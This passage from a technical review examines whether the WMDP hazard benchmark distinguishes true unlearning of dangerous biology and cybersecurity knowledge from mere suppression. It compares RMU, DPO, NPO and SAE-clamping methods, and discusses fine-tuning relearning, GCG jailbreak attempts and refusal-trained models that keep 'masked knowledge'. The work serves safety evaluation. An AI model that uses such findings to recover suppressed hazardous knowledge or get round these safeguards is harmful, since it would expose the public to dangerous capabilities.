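The refusal-trained model has the lowest hazard score. Its lead over RMU is small, and a two-point gap on 1,273 questions could easily be chance, but the critics' argument only requires the scores to be about equal. Łucki and colleagues later recovered much of the lost accuracy from all three models, so the similar scores didn't depend on the knowledge being gone.

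DPO did more here than teach the model to refuse, though. In their notation, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the refusal, $y_l$ is the rejected correct option, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The other symbols have the same meaning as in the formula for NPO. The first fraction grows as the model becomes readier to refuse, and the second shrinks as it becomes less likely to give the correct option. Deleting the first fraction leaves the NPO loss, apart from a constant factor of 2. DPO and NPO therefore push down correct answers in much the same way, and it is no great surprise that their scores are alike. A model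 trained on refusals alone, without any push against the correct option, might have kept a higher score.

In the MMLU column, DPO lowered the model's score by 8.4 points and RMU by only one, so anyone who looked at both columns would still prefer RMU. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*. Plain gradient ascent lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy to about chance, with 24.7% on biology and 24.3% on cybersecurity. But its accuracy on MMLU, where they focused on subjects close to the hazardous ones, also fell, from 60.8% to 24.3%. This kind of failure is easy to detect with MMLU, but they conclude that low WMDP accuracy alone is insufficient evidence of selective forgetting.

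Suppression that stays within the hazardous subject is much harder to catch. The clearest example is Embedding-Corrupted Prompts, a method by Liu and colleagues (2024) that places a small classifier in front of an unmodified model. When the classifier detects a hazardous prompt, the method adds noise to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, so the model answers badly. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that it beat every other method on WMDP, but they left it out of their tests because all the knowledge stays in the weights. They consider it no different from a safety filter that returns a stock refusal.

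The method that Wang and colleagues propose is a less extreme example. It inserts small adapters between a model's existing layers and keeps all the original weights frozen, so taking the adapters out restores the original model, as they note. On Zephyr-7B, the method did slightly better than RMU on average WMDP accuracy (35.4% against 35.6%, where lower is better) and clearly better on MMLU (48.7% against 42.4%). Methods that leave the original weights untouched can evidently beat RMU by the benchmark's own measures.

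### Why precise removal may stay above 25%

The complaint so far has been that suppression scores as well as removal. Suppression may even score better, because a method that removes only the intended knowledge might be unable to lower accuracy to 25%.

One reason is that the forget texts and the test questions don't fully match. Hu and colleagues encountered this with their method, SHRED, which lowers the probability of the least predictable words in a forget text because these tend to include names, dates and technical terms. Such a method can only affect what the texts contain. To measure the overlap, they searched the forget texts for every word of at least seven characters in each correct answer, excluding common words. They found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

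Hu and colleagues then read the first five cybersecurity matches and judged four of them to be coincidences. In one, the text and the question both used the word "address", but with unrelated meanings. Another question asked what a short program prints, which a model has to work out rather than recall from a document. Only one text contained something close to the answer. From this, they estimate that the forget texts contain the knowledge tested by roughly 10 to 15% of the cybersecurity questions.

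Five questions are far too few for such an estimate. One genuine match in five is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 72%, so the share of questions taught by the texts could be anywhere from almost none to a third. The word search probably also missed some real matches, since answers made up of numbers or short commands have no words long enough to count. But some mismatch is plausible. Easley and Farquhar criticize the same cybersecurity texts, many of which were copies of web pages with no more than three meaningful sentences among the menus and buttons.

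Suppose the forget texts do teach 15% of the questions, and that Zephyr-7B's accuracy on those matches its overall 44.0%. Removing only this knowledge would lower accuracy on those questions to chance, 25%, and overall accuracy to about 41%. RMU lowered overall accuracy to 28.2%. Hu and colleagues report that SHRED lowered cybersecurity accuracy by only about 3 to 5 points, and that more aggressive training lowered it further but ruined the model's MMLU score. They argue that RMU scores so much better because it disrupts the model's reasoning about the whole subject, including on questions that the forget texts never taught. They have an interest in this explanation, since it excuses a weak result. They grant that WMDP is useful for measuring whether a model retains a hazardous capability. If the goal is to remove the whole subject, and the forget texts are only examples of it, the mismatch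 between the texts and the questions is not necessarily a flaw.

Harmless questions are a problem even on that broader goal. Easley and Farquhar had people read a sample of 128 of the cybersecurity questions, and judged that 20 of them tested nothing dangerous. Their examples are about everyday commands that any computing student would learn. An ideal method would leave this knowledge alone. If $h$ is the share of harmless questions and $a$ is the model's accuracy on them, the score after perfect unlearning is

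$$F = 0.25\,(1-h) + a\,h$$

Their model, Gemma 2 9B, started at 58% on the whole cybersecurity test. With $a = 0.58$ and $h = 20/128$, the floor $F$ comes to about 30%. Easley and Farquhar consider this conservative, because the harmless questions tend to be easier than the rest. If the model got all of them right, the floor would be about 37%. (Sampling error in the share of harmless questions moves the lower figure by only two points or so in either direction.)

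For Zephyr-7B, which started at 44.0%, the same formula gives a floor between 28% and 37%. RMU's 28.2% is at the bottom of that range. Unless Zephyr did no better on the easy questions than on the hard ones, RMU must also have made it lose some harmless answers, and each loss improved its hazard score.

Shortcuts in the wording can raise the floor further, as TOFU shows. TOFU's questions are about invented authors, so a model that hasn't been trained on them can't know the answers. Gemma 2 9B still got more than 63% of the multiple-choice questions right without that training, and Easley and Farquhar had to discard the questions it could guess. WMDP's shortcuts are probably weaker, but they also raise the floor. A developer who aimed for a realistic floor would stop early and rank below one who kept pushing accuracy toward 25%.

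This may have happened in Easley and Farquhar's own comparison with RMU. Their method, LIRA, changes how a model internally represents a hazardous question so that it resembles a harmless one. They stopped training once accuracy fell below 38%, in line with their floor. On Gemma 2 9B, RMU did better on the usual measure, lowering multiple-choice accuracy by 24.0 points to LIRA's 21.2, but it had less effect on written answers. The cross-entropy of the correct written answers, which rises as the model becomes less likely to produce them, increased by 1.7 for RMU and 5.4 for LIRA. This result comes from only one model, however, and on Llama 3.1 8B LIRA did better on both measures. LIRA may not remove knowledge either, since Easley and Farquhar say there is no guarantee that it does more than stop the model from expressing it.

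### From a biased score to sparse autoencoders

The argument that the questions don't match the forget texts is strongest for cybersecurity, but Farrell and colleagues compared clamping with RMU on biology. For more than nine in ten biology questions, a word from the correct answer appears in the forget texts. Nobody has read a sample of those matches to see how many are genuine, but the biology questions probably match their forget texts much better than the cybersecurity questions do.

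Clamping did worse than RMU on MMLU, but not on the hazard score. A hazard score that rewards suppression could explain this only indirectly, if RMU had an easier way of producing wrong letters and so did less damage elsewhere. A habit of answering A only on biology text would be one such way, since it would barely affect questions about history or geography. Testing this would require checking whether the RMU-treated model also favors A on MMLU, which Farrell and colleagues don't report.

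Even if RMU's low score came entirely from suppression, that would not show that clamping does any better. Like Embedding-Corrupted Prompts, clamping leaves the weights unchanged, so a benchmark that gives full credit for suppression should have suited both methods equally well. The benchmark could have hidden a real strength of SAE methods only if they remove knowledge that fine-tuning leaves in place, and the case against the benchmark includes no evidence that they do.

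## The case that the benchmark tests what it was built to test

Li and colleagues designed their evaluation around people who can reach a model only through an interface. If they can't get hazardous answers out of the model, whether the knowledge is still in the weights makes little difference to public safety. On this view, giving suppression full credit is not a mistake.

### Unlearning in the outputs only

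Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, make the same assumption explicitly. Theirs is the method that puts a classifier in front of an unmodified model and adds noise to hazardous prompts. Their aim is "weak unlearning", which concerns only a model's outputs. Let $\theta_u$ be the unlearned model and $\theta_r$ a model that never saw the forget set (in other words, a filtered model). Let $h(x;\theta)$ be a model's output for prompt $x$, and $m_i$ some measure of that output, such as accuracy. Weak unlearning requires

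$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[m_i\left(h(x;\theta_u)\right)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[m_i\left(h(x;\theta_r)\right)\right]} \approx 1$$

for every measure on a chosen list, separately on the forget set, the retain set and general text. This condition is only as demanding as the list. If the list contains nothing but multiple-choice accuracy, the unlearned model has to match a single number on each kind of text.

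A stock refusal doesn't qualify as weak unlearning, because a model that had never seen the hazardous texts would try to answer. This is why Liu and colleagues add noise instead of blocking the prompt. They have no filtered model to compare with on WMDP, so they need a stand-in for the denominator, and for this kind of task they suggest random guessing. They tuned the strength of the noise on Zephyr-7B, using 100 questions and answers written by GPT-4, and then kept that strength for every other model. They report these accuracies, in percent:

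| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.2 | 43.1 | 58.9 |
| RMU | 29.7 | 28.1 | 57.5 |
| Embedding-Corrupted Prompts | 24.7 | 24.4 | 58.9 |

Embedding-Corrupted Prompts lowered the biology accuracy of DeepSeek-V2-Chat, a 236-billion-parameter model, from 76.5% to 23.2% and left its MMLU accuracy at 74.7%. The method also spared closely related subjects in a separate test of unlearning economics, law and physics. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on jurisprudence, one of the subjects to be kept, from 74.1% to 37.0%, while Embedding-Corrupted Prompts didn't change it.

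When a method that removes no knowledge ranks first, the ranking looks right for a provider who worries only about people sending prompts, even if a critic would take it as proof that the benchmark is faulty. The method blocks the answers and barely affects the model's other abilities. Intact weights can also be useful. Li and colleagues propose that providers serve the unlearned model to ordinary users and the original to approved ones, such as virologists and security researchers. With a method that leaves the weights unchanged, one copy of the model could serve both groups.

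This defense requires a model that can't be made to answer. A low score doesn't quite show that, because WMDP asks each question once, in one format. Li and colleagues did test Yi-34B with GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply when added to a prompt. They used one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. The attack succeeded against the original model in under 50 steps, but the RMU-treated model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on an A100 GPU. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one attack on two prompts, and Li and colleagues describe the experiment as qualitative.

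### Why a plain refusal need not lower the score

Letter scoring is a stricter test of an unlearning method than reading the model's reply. Suppose a model that has learned to refuse questions about metals is given this invented question: *Which of these metals is liquid at room temperature? A. Iron. B. Mercury. C. Tin. D. Zinc.* It assigns a probability of 0.93 to "I", the first word of "I can't help with that", 0.04 to B, and 0.01 or less to each of the other letters. Someone reading the refusal might conclude that the knowledge was removed. Letter scoring compares only the probabilities of the four letters, so it selects B and records a correct answer.

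Letter scoring still works when a model's reply would be nonsense, because the four letters can be ranked by score. It also fits the attacker Li and colleagues had in mind, since a user who can see token scores could compare those of the four letters to find the model's top answer even when it refuses to reply.

There is some evidence that refusal training leaves the ranking of the answer letters largely intact. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, compared nine unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions, using Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B. One method, IDK+AP, trains a model to reply to forget-set questions with refusals such as "I don't know". The trained model often refused open questions but kept a high accuracy on the multiple-choice versions, so letter scoring detected what Gu and colleagues call "masked knowledge".

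The refusal-trained control of Łucki and colleagues scored 27.9%, close to chance, which seems to contradict this. The most likely reason for the difference is that the control's training also penalized the correct option, which IDK+AP, as Gu and colleagues describe it, does not do. But the two experiments weren't designed as a comparison and may differ in other ways.

RMU's low score doesn't come from refusals. In tests by Gu and colleagues, the RMU-treated model refused 1.4% of open questions, compared with 1.9% for the original model. When they trained the RMU-treated model further to say that it didn't know, it refused 63.4% of the questions at first, but only 26.2% both at first and after a mild follow-up. The model therefore dropped about three in five of its refusals without any attack. The answers that followed may have been wrong, since RMU had already lowered the model's accuracy,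 but a provider who relied on the refusals alone would have little protection.

Scoring by answer letter does not correct for a model's tendency to choose by position. Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, "I don't know", always at E, and found that models treated with NPO and similar methods chose it very often. When they replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California, the models still chose E at similarly high rates. After they shuffled the positions, the NPO-treated model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7% of the time, both near the 20% expected from guessing, which shows that it had been choosing E regardless of its text.

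### What a failed probe can show

Li and colleagues write that accuracy "fails to assess whether knowledge has been fully removed", because a model may have more knowledge than its outputs show. They therefore used linear probes to examine the activations of RMU-treated models.

A linear probe is a very simple classifier that learns to read something from a model's activations while the model itself stays fixed. Given the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ at some layer, a four-way probe computes a score for each letter $k$,

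$$s_k = \mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_k,$$

and picks the letter with the highest score. The vectors $\mathbf{w}_k$ and the numbers $b_k$ are what the probe learns from examples. Imagine a model that always answers with the letter after the correct one. It would score 0% on the benchmark, but a probe could learn to undo the shift and get almost everything right.

Li and colleagues trained their probes on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions, tested them on the other half, and repeated this at every layer. For both subjects and both model sizes, the probes did only slightly better than chance. Li and colleagues concluded that RMU alters the model enough to prevent recall, rather than merely hiding the information superficially.

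This supports the interface defense fairly well. If a classifier trained on the activations can't find the right letter, a user who sees only the outputs probably can't find it either, at least with prompts like these. (A probe can also fail for lack of data. Half of the biology questions is about 636 examples, while a four-way probe on Zephyr-7B has more than 16,000 numbers to learn, so its failure means most where the same kind of probe succeeds on the original model.)

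The result is much weaker evidence of removal, because a probe reads activations and the knowledge could remain in the weights. RMU breaks the model's processing at an early layer, so the later activations may contain no answer for a probe to find, even if the unchanged weights of the later layers still hold the facts. A failed probe therefore doesn't rule out recovering the knowledge by other means. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that removing a chosen direction from the activations substantially raised the biology accuracy of an RMU-treated model.

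An evaluator could also train a linear probe on the output logits. This would be closer to what an attacker could do through an interface, where Liu and colleagues assume users can see output-token logits. It would catch the imaginary model that shifts every answer by one letter. But Embedding-Corrupted Prompts leaves the original model's weights unchanged, so all the knowledge would still be there whatever the probe found. If the probe failed, that would be good evidence that the outputs don't leak the answers, but no evidence that the model has lost them.

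### What the withheld questions add

The 122 withheld biology questions address a different worry, that a model could do badly on WMDP and still know the most dangerous information. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on them was close to its public score both before and after RMU, and Li and colleagues say this demonstrates empirically that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable for malicious use. That claim is too strong, because the evidence comes from one model, before and after one method, answering multiple-choice questions. With only 122 questions, a score near chance also has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which could hide a modest amount of remaining knowledge.

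A method that only suppresses answers should do well on this check. If RMU disrupts the model whenever a text looks like virology, it will also disrupt the model on the private questions. A method that removed exactly the facts in the forget texts might do worse, since some private questions could depend on facts found elsewhere. The check gives providers that offer a model through an interface what they need, which is some reason to trust the public questions as a stand-in for more sensitive ones, but it can't help anyone decide between suppression and removal.

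### How later papers describe a low score

The original paper warns that accuracy can't establish full removal, so the critics disagree partly with later users of the benchmark, some of whom have dropped the warning. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) states that "Lower accuracy implies more successful forgetting." *UnlearningSoup* (2026) uses accuracy on WMDP as a measure of unlearning performance and combines the biology and cybersecurity results into one number called "Forget Acc".

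Gu and colleagues are more careful when they conclude that a model has kept knowledge than when they conclude that it has lost it. If a model refuses but still ranks the letters correctly, they rightly conclude that it has kept the knowledge. When accuracy is low, they write that RMU has "successfully erased the target knowledge", although they acknowledge that they did not study relearning extensively. Low accuracy doesn't show that knowledge is absent as reliably as high accuracy shows that it is present.

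*ICCU* (2026) describes WMDP in terms that fit the interface defense much better, as a measure of whether a model "can be prevented from disclosing potentially dangerous information". This describes suppression, and a low score supports a claim of suppression without any assumption about the weights, subject to the doubts about prompts and formats.

The looser wording also appears in the original paper. Li and colleagues write that even after a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training), unlearned models lack the knowledge that malicious users need, and that unlearning can expunge hazardous knowledge from open models before their release. Both statements describe removal, and the second is hard to reconcile with their own finding that fine-tuning restored the lost cybersecurity accuracy. Later authors who took a low score to mean forgetting could have found support in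 that paper, although Li and colleagues also warn against that reading there.

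## The case that clamping is suppression too

Clamping, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) method, leaves the knowledge in the model's weights, as Farrell and colleagues acknowledge. The further training needed to recover any accuracy $a$ that the original model could reach, $N_{\text{unlearned}}(a)$, is therefore zero. A model treated with RMU needs at least some further training to recover, so clamping is a purer case of suppression than RMU. The suspicion that hazard benchmarks are unfair to SAEs assumes the opposite, that fine-tuning suppresses knowledge while SAE methods do something closer to removal.

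A feature's strength describes only the activations at one layer on one text, not the weights that later layers use to recall a fact. Clamping a feature labeled "viral infections" therefore leaves those weights unchanged, even though the feature may seem to be where the model's knowledge of virology is stored.

If the benchmark rewards suppression, a clamp with fewer side effects should be able to outperform RMU on the same questions without removing any knowledge. Two groups built such clamps in the spring of 2025.

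### Clamping only when a text looks hazardous

In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues propose Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), which checks a whole prompt before deciding whether to clamp anything. They begin by scoring every feature on the forget set and the retain set by its average squared strength, and take the ratio:

$$r_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{forget}}}\left[f_i^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{retain}}}\left[f_i^2\right]}$$

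For biology, they keep the 5% of features with the highest ratios, about 800 of the SAE's 16,000. They then pick the 20 of these with the highest scores on the forget set.

They square the strengths because of a simplified model of how features affect the output. If the output responds linearly to feature $i$, setting the feature to zero changes the output distribution by an amount proportional to $f_i^2$. The constant of proportionality differs between features but cancels in the ratio. DSG instead sets features to $-c$, and under the same assumptions the effect then grows with $(f_i + c)^2$, as Muhamed and colleagues note. With $c = 500$, features of strength 2 and strength 10 would differ in effect by only about 3%, other things being equal. The ratio is probably more useful for finding features that respond to the hazardous subject than for predicting what a clamp will do.

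The next step is to measure how much of a prompt activates the chosen features. For a prompt $x$ with $T$ tokens and a set $S$ of chosen features, DSG computes

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[f_i(t) > 0 \text{ for at least one } i \in S\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if any chosen feature fires at token $t$ and 0 otherwise. Muhamed and colleagues compute this share for each text in the retain set, which is Wikitext, and set the threshold $\tau$ at the 95th percentile. About 5% of the retain texts therefore exceed it.

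Suppose the chosen features respond to words about infection, and the threshold is 10%. In a 40-token question about medieval trade, the features might fire only on the word "plague", so $\rho$ is 2.5% and DSG doesn't intervene. In a 40-token question about why people catch colds in winter, they might fire on 12 tokens, so $\rho$ is 30% and DSG clamps them.

Once it opens, DSG sets every chosen feature to $-c$ at every token, including tokens where the feature wasn't firing:

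$$\mathbf{x}'_t = \mathbf{x}_t - \sum_{i \in S}\left(f_i(t) + c\right)\mathbf{d}_i$$

Farrell and colleagues' clamp acts only at the tokens where a feature fires, so DSG changes activations less on most prompts and much more on the ones it flags. DSG's best biology setting used 20 features and $c = 500$. If the 20 directions were at right angles to one another, the shift at each token would be at least $500\sqrt{20} \approx 2{,}240$ units long, compared with about 20 units in the single-feature experiment on evolution. RMU also gives later layers oversized activations whenever the text looks hazardous. The main difference is that RMU trains the weights to do this, while DSG does it in code.

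### The ranking reversed on the same questions

Muhamed and colleagues tested DSG on gemma-2-2b-it, the newer of the two models that Farrell and colleagues had used. They filtered the questions as in SAEBench, which left 522 on biology and 275 on cybersecurity, and likewise allowed only settings that kept at least 99% of MMLU accuracy. These are the lowest hazard scores under that rule, in percent:

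| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| NPO | 97.95 | 96.36 |
| SCRUB | 94.97 | 97.82 |
| Clamping without a gate | 59.22 | 52.73 |
| RMU | 50.00 | 88.00 |
| DSG | 29.64 | 26.74 |

On biology, RMU still slightly beats the clamp of Farrell and colleagues, and DSG beats both by a wide margin. On cybersecurity, even the clamp without a gate is far ahead of RMU. Muhamed and colleagues attribute RMU's weak result there to the smaller forget set. Whatever the cause, an SAE method went from trailing RMU to beating it on the same multiple-choice questions without changing any of the model's weights.

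The gate helps because ungated clamping lost on side effects. A clamp without a gate intervenes on any prompt where a chosen feature fires at all, while DSG intervenes only where $\rho$ exceeds $\tau$. On harmless text, the chance of an intervention becomes

$$\Pr(\rho > \tau) = \Pr(\rho > 0) - \Pr(0 < \rho \le \tau)$$

and everything in the last term is damage avoided. The same equation holds for hazardous text, where the last term consists of hazardous prompts that DSG lets through. A gate is therefore worth having if stray activations are common in harmless prompts and hazardous prompts nearly always have a high $\rho$. On this benchmark they mostly do, according to the distributions that Muhamed and colleagues plot for WMDP and MMLU questions.

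With fewer harmless prompts at risk, the clamp can be much stronger. Under the 99% rule, ungated clamping did best on biology with 5 features at a strength of 200, whereas DSG could use 20 features at 500. When Muhamed and colleagues turned the gate off but kept their own choice of features, strengths above 100 lowered both the hazard score and MMLU accuracy. Their way of choosing features also helped, lowering biology accuracy by 8% on average compared with choosing by frequency.

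The size of DSG's lead depends on a strict rule about side effects. After the same filtering, the MMLU test had 305 questions for biology and 371 for cybersecurity, so a method could get at most three wrong in either. NPO hardly lowered the hazard score under this rule, although it brought Zephyr-7B close to chance when Łucki and colleagues let it lose six points on MMLU. RMU might also have looked better with a looser limit, although the listed search already covers more combinations of settings for RMU (280) than for DSG (48).

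A more serious weakness is that neither test covers the harmless subjects that DSG is most likely to damage. The biology test uses SAEBench's four MMLU subjects, which don't include biology. For the cybersecurity test, Muhamed and colleagues replaced computer science with biology. DSG would therefore pass both tests even if its gate opened for all biology in the first and all computing in the second.

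Such a gate may even be enough to outperform other unlearning methods. In one experiment, DSG used no forget set, and its features came instead from searching Neuronpedia, a public catalog of labeled SAE features, for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and taking the 20 most relevant features for each. Of the versions tested at several thresholds, the best still outperformed RMU and ungated clamping. Like Embedding-Corrupted Prompts, DSG pairs a detector for the subject with a way to spoil the answer.

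Some evidence suggests that the gate can be more selective than this. On MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting news articles or books, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned the model on BBC articles and then tried to make it forget some of them. DSG lowered the score for knowledge of the forget set from 29.5 to 0.4, while the score for the retain set, also BBC articles, fell only from 26.8 to 25.7. Nobody has shown that this method can separate hazardous from harmless virology as selectively.

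DSG's results are strong evidence against the idea that a bias toward suppression lowered the scores of SAE methods. Once a gate reduced the damage that clamping did to unrelated answers, clamping scored better than RMU on the benchmark.

### A relearning test with the clamp left on

Muhamed and colleagues also report that DSG resists relearning better than RMU, which sounds like evidence of removal. Their experiment concerns users who can fine-tune the model through an interface but can't edit its weights directly or turn off the clamp. The researchers fine-tuned several versions of the model for ten passes through the WMDP biology test questions. In some versions the clamp was on during fine-tuning, during the test afterward, or both.

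| Starting model | Clamp during fine-tuning | Clamp during the test | Biology accuracy over ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Off | Off | Falls at first, then rises |
| Original | Off | On | Rises slowly |
| Original | On | Off | Near 25% for about six passes, then rises |
| Original | On | On | Near 25% for about seven passes |
| RMU | Off | Off | Rises quickly, and ends above the fine-tuned original |
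| RMU | Off | On | Near 25% throughout |

Since the training data were the test questions, a rising score doesn't show that old knowledge came back. RMU's fast rise may be partly recovery and partly memorization, and this design can't separate them.

The strongest evidence that clamping suppresses answers is in the two RMU rows. Muhamed and colleagues say they added the clamp after fine-tuning here, so both rows should come from the same weights. Without the clamp, the fine-tuned RMU model answers the biology questions better than the original model does after fine-tuning. Its accuracy drops to about 25%, or chance, when the clamp is on, even though it has just learned the answers to these same questions.

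When the model was fine-tuned with the clamp on, its accuracy stayed near chance for about six passes, even when it was tested with the clamp off. Muhamed and colleagues point to the higher training loss on the biology questions and suggest that the model had to develop new circuits instead of reactivating suppressed knowledge. They may be right, but the result shows how hard it is to learn while a clamp disrupts the activations, and little about what the weights contained beforehand. Someone who holds the weights has no reason to fine-tune with the clamp on.

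The experiment does show that the clamp has a practical advantage for a provider. It still detects biology text after fine-tuning because fine-tuning barely changes the activations it depends on, which Muhamed and colleagues confirm by comparing them before and after. RMU offers no such protection once a customer has changed the weights. But the experiment never reapplies RMU after fine-tuning, as Li and colleagues had proposed that providers do. Reapplying it would make the comparison fairer, although the clamp would still have the advantage of needing no further training.

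Muhamed and colleagues write that DSG makes outputs related to the targeted knowledge less likely, and that traces of that knowledge may persist.

### Conditional clamping

A month before DSG, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues had tried to make clamping more selective in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*. They worked with gemma-2-2b, the version of the model without instruction tuning, and an SAE at layer 7. They observed that features were rarely exactly zero, so a clamp that acts whenever a strength is above zero would act far too often. (This is a surprising observation, since an SAE is supposed to leave most of its features inactive on any given token.)

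The simpler method, Clamp Prime, raises the trigger threshold slightly above zero. The other, Refusal Clamp, uses the biology features only as a trigger. When any of them exceeds the threshold, the method sets a single unrelated feature, which Neuronpedia labels as having to do with refusal, to a large negative number.

To compare methods, Khoriaty and colleagues combined forgetting and side effects into one score. Let $R$ be the share of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps, limited to at most 1. The score is

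$$\text{Alignment} = R_{\text{good}}\,(1 - R_{\text{bad}})$$

where $R_{\text{good}}$ comes from four MMLU subjects and $R_{\text{bad}}$ from all 1,273 biology questions. A perfect method would score 1.

| Method | WMDP biology, % | Four MMLU subjects, % | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.60 | 57.10 | 0 |
| RMU | 31.50 | 58.34 | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.85 | 55.17 | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.18 | 53.52 | 0.823 |

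Refusal Clamp has the best combined score, but it lowered MMLU by 3.6 points, while RMU did not lower it at all. A limit on MMLU loss like SAEBench's would exclude both clamps, and RMU would remain the better method. The comparison also slightly favors the clamps, as Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the clamped features by contrasting hazardous with harmless biology, but used Wikitext as the retain set for RMU, which may have led RMU to treat all biology as hazardous. One of the four MMLU subjects, human aging, includes some biology.

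Refusal Clamp's effect on the model is more informative than its score. Biology accuracy fell almost to chance, although clamping a refusal feature to a large negative value should make the model readier to answer if the feature's label is right. In a small test that used an automated search for prompts that would produce a target answer, both the clamped model and the RMU-treated one kept writing gibberish. The clamp seems to work by pushing activations so far from their usual values that later layers can't use them, and the feature's meaning hardly matters. The clamp leaves the stored facts unchanged. Khoriaty and colleagues call it trivial for someone with the weights to remove the clamp, and conclude that the method suits only closed-weight models.

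### Using SAE features to change the weights

SAE features can also guide fine-tuning, which changes the weights themselves, so the effect lasts without any extra code running alongside the model. Among SAE methods, only those that change the weights could count as removing knowledge, if removal is measured by how much training the model needs to relearn it.

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2026; preprint August 2025) starts from the same objection to clamping, that it doesn't work for openly published weights. The method selects features that activate on more tokens of the forget set than of the retain set, and keeps those whose total activation on the forget set is at least three times that on the retain set. It then trains the model to keep these features' activations low on hazardous text.

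The training objective has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{coherence}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}$ penalizes the strength of the chosen features on forget-set tokens. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ penalizes any drift from the original activations on retain-set text, as in RMU. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{coherence}}$ does the same at the final layer for 20 harmless texts about the subject, to keep the model's writing fluent. RMU moves the whole activation vector on hazardous text, while CRISP targets only the directions that the SAE associates with the hazard. CRISP is trained with LoRA, which adds small low-rank matrices to the existing weights instead of editing them directly.

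Ashuach and colleagues compared CRISP with RMU on two models, trying 200 settings per method. They chose settings on half of the questions and tested on the other half. Their harmless questions come from high school and college courses in biology (for the biology test) or computer science (for cybersecurity), the neighboring subjects that the DSG comparison left out. Accuracies are in percent:

| Model and test | Original | RMU | CRISP |
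|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, WMDP biology | 68.29 | 34.54 | 30.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless biology | 76.81 | 67.75 | 74.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WMDP cybersecurity | 40.95 | 33.70 | 29.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless computer science | 54.00 | 55.00 | 53.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B, WMDP biology | 55.26 | 27.79 | 29.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B, harmless biology | 55.27 | 48.77 | 54.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B, WMDP cybersecurity | 33.90 | 28.67 | 27.26 |
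| Gemma-2-2B, harmless computer science | 39.00 | 36.00 | 38.00 |

CRISP's clearest advantage over RMU was on harmless biology, where RMU lowered scores by six to nine points and CRISP by at most three. The differences on cybersecurity were smaller, and on Llama, CRISP lowered the full MMLU score by 2.3 points while RMU left it unchanged. CRISP also damaged writing less. After biology unlearning on Llama, a language-model judge rated CRISP's fluency 0.77 out of 2, compared with 0.56 for RMU and 1.24 for the original model.

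These results again show an SAE method ahead of RMU on a multiple-choice benchmark, this time with better measures of side effects, but they don't show that the knowledge is gone. Ashuach and colleagues report no relearning test, and they say that residual information may persist and that robustness to adversarial extraction is an open question. There is also some reason to doubt that the knowledge was removed, because the training changes weights only in layers 3 to 9. Facts stored in later layers could survive intact if the earlier layers no longer pass on the signals needed to retrieve them.

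The other method is SAE-Guided Subspace Projection Unlearning (SSPU), from Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who proposed the removable adapters.) SSPU resembles RMU more closely than CRISP does. It ranks features much as DSG does, then takes the directions of the most and least relevant features and builds a subspace from each group. Call the projections onto them $P_{\text{rel}}$ and $P_{\text{irr}}$. RMU pushes hazardous activations toward a random direction, and SSPU pushes them toward a random direction $\mathbf{r}$ that it first projects onto the irrelevant subspace:

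$$\mathbf{c} = \gamma\,\frac{P_{\text{irr}}\,\mathbf{r}}{\left\|P_{\text{irr}}\,\mathbf{r}\right\|_2}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the length of the target vector $\mathbf{c}$. The loss on retained text is the same as RMU's. An added penalty discourages weight changes that fall outside the relevant subspace:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \sum_p \left\|\left(I - P_{\text{rel}}\right)\left(p - p_0\right)\right\|_2^2$$

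where $p$ is a trainable weight matrix, $p_0$ is its original value and $I$ is the identity matrix. Wang and colleagues describe the irrelevant subspace as orthogonal to every direction associated with the hazard. Nothing in their construction guarantees this, since they compute the two subspaces separately, and pushing activations into one may leave part of them in the other.

They tested the method on gemma-2-2b-it with the cybersecurity questions, and measured side effects on MMLU, on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and on GSM8K (school mathematics). These are the accuracies, in percent:

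| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.59 | 56.83 | 49.20 | 43.75 |
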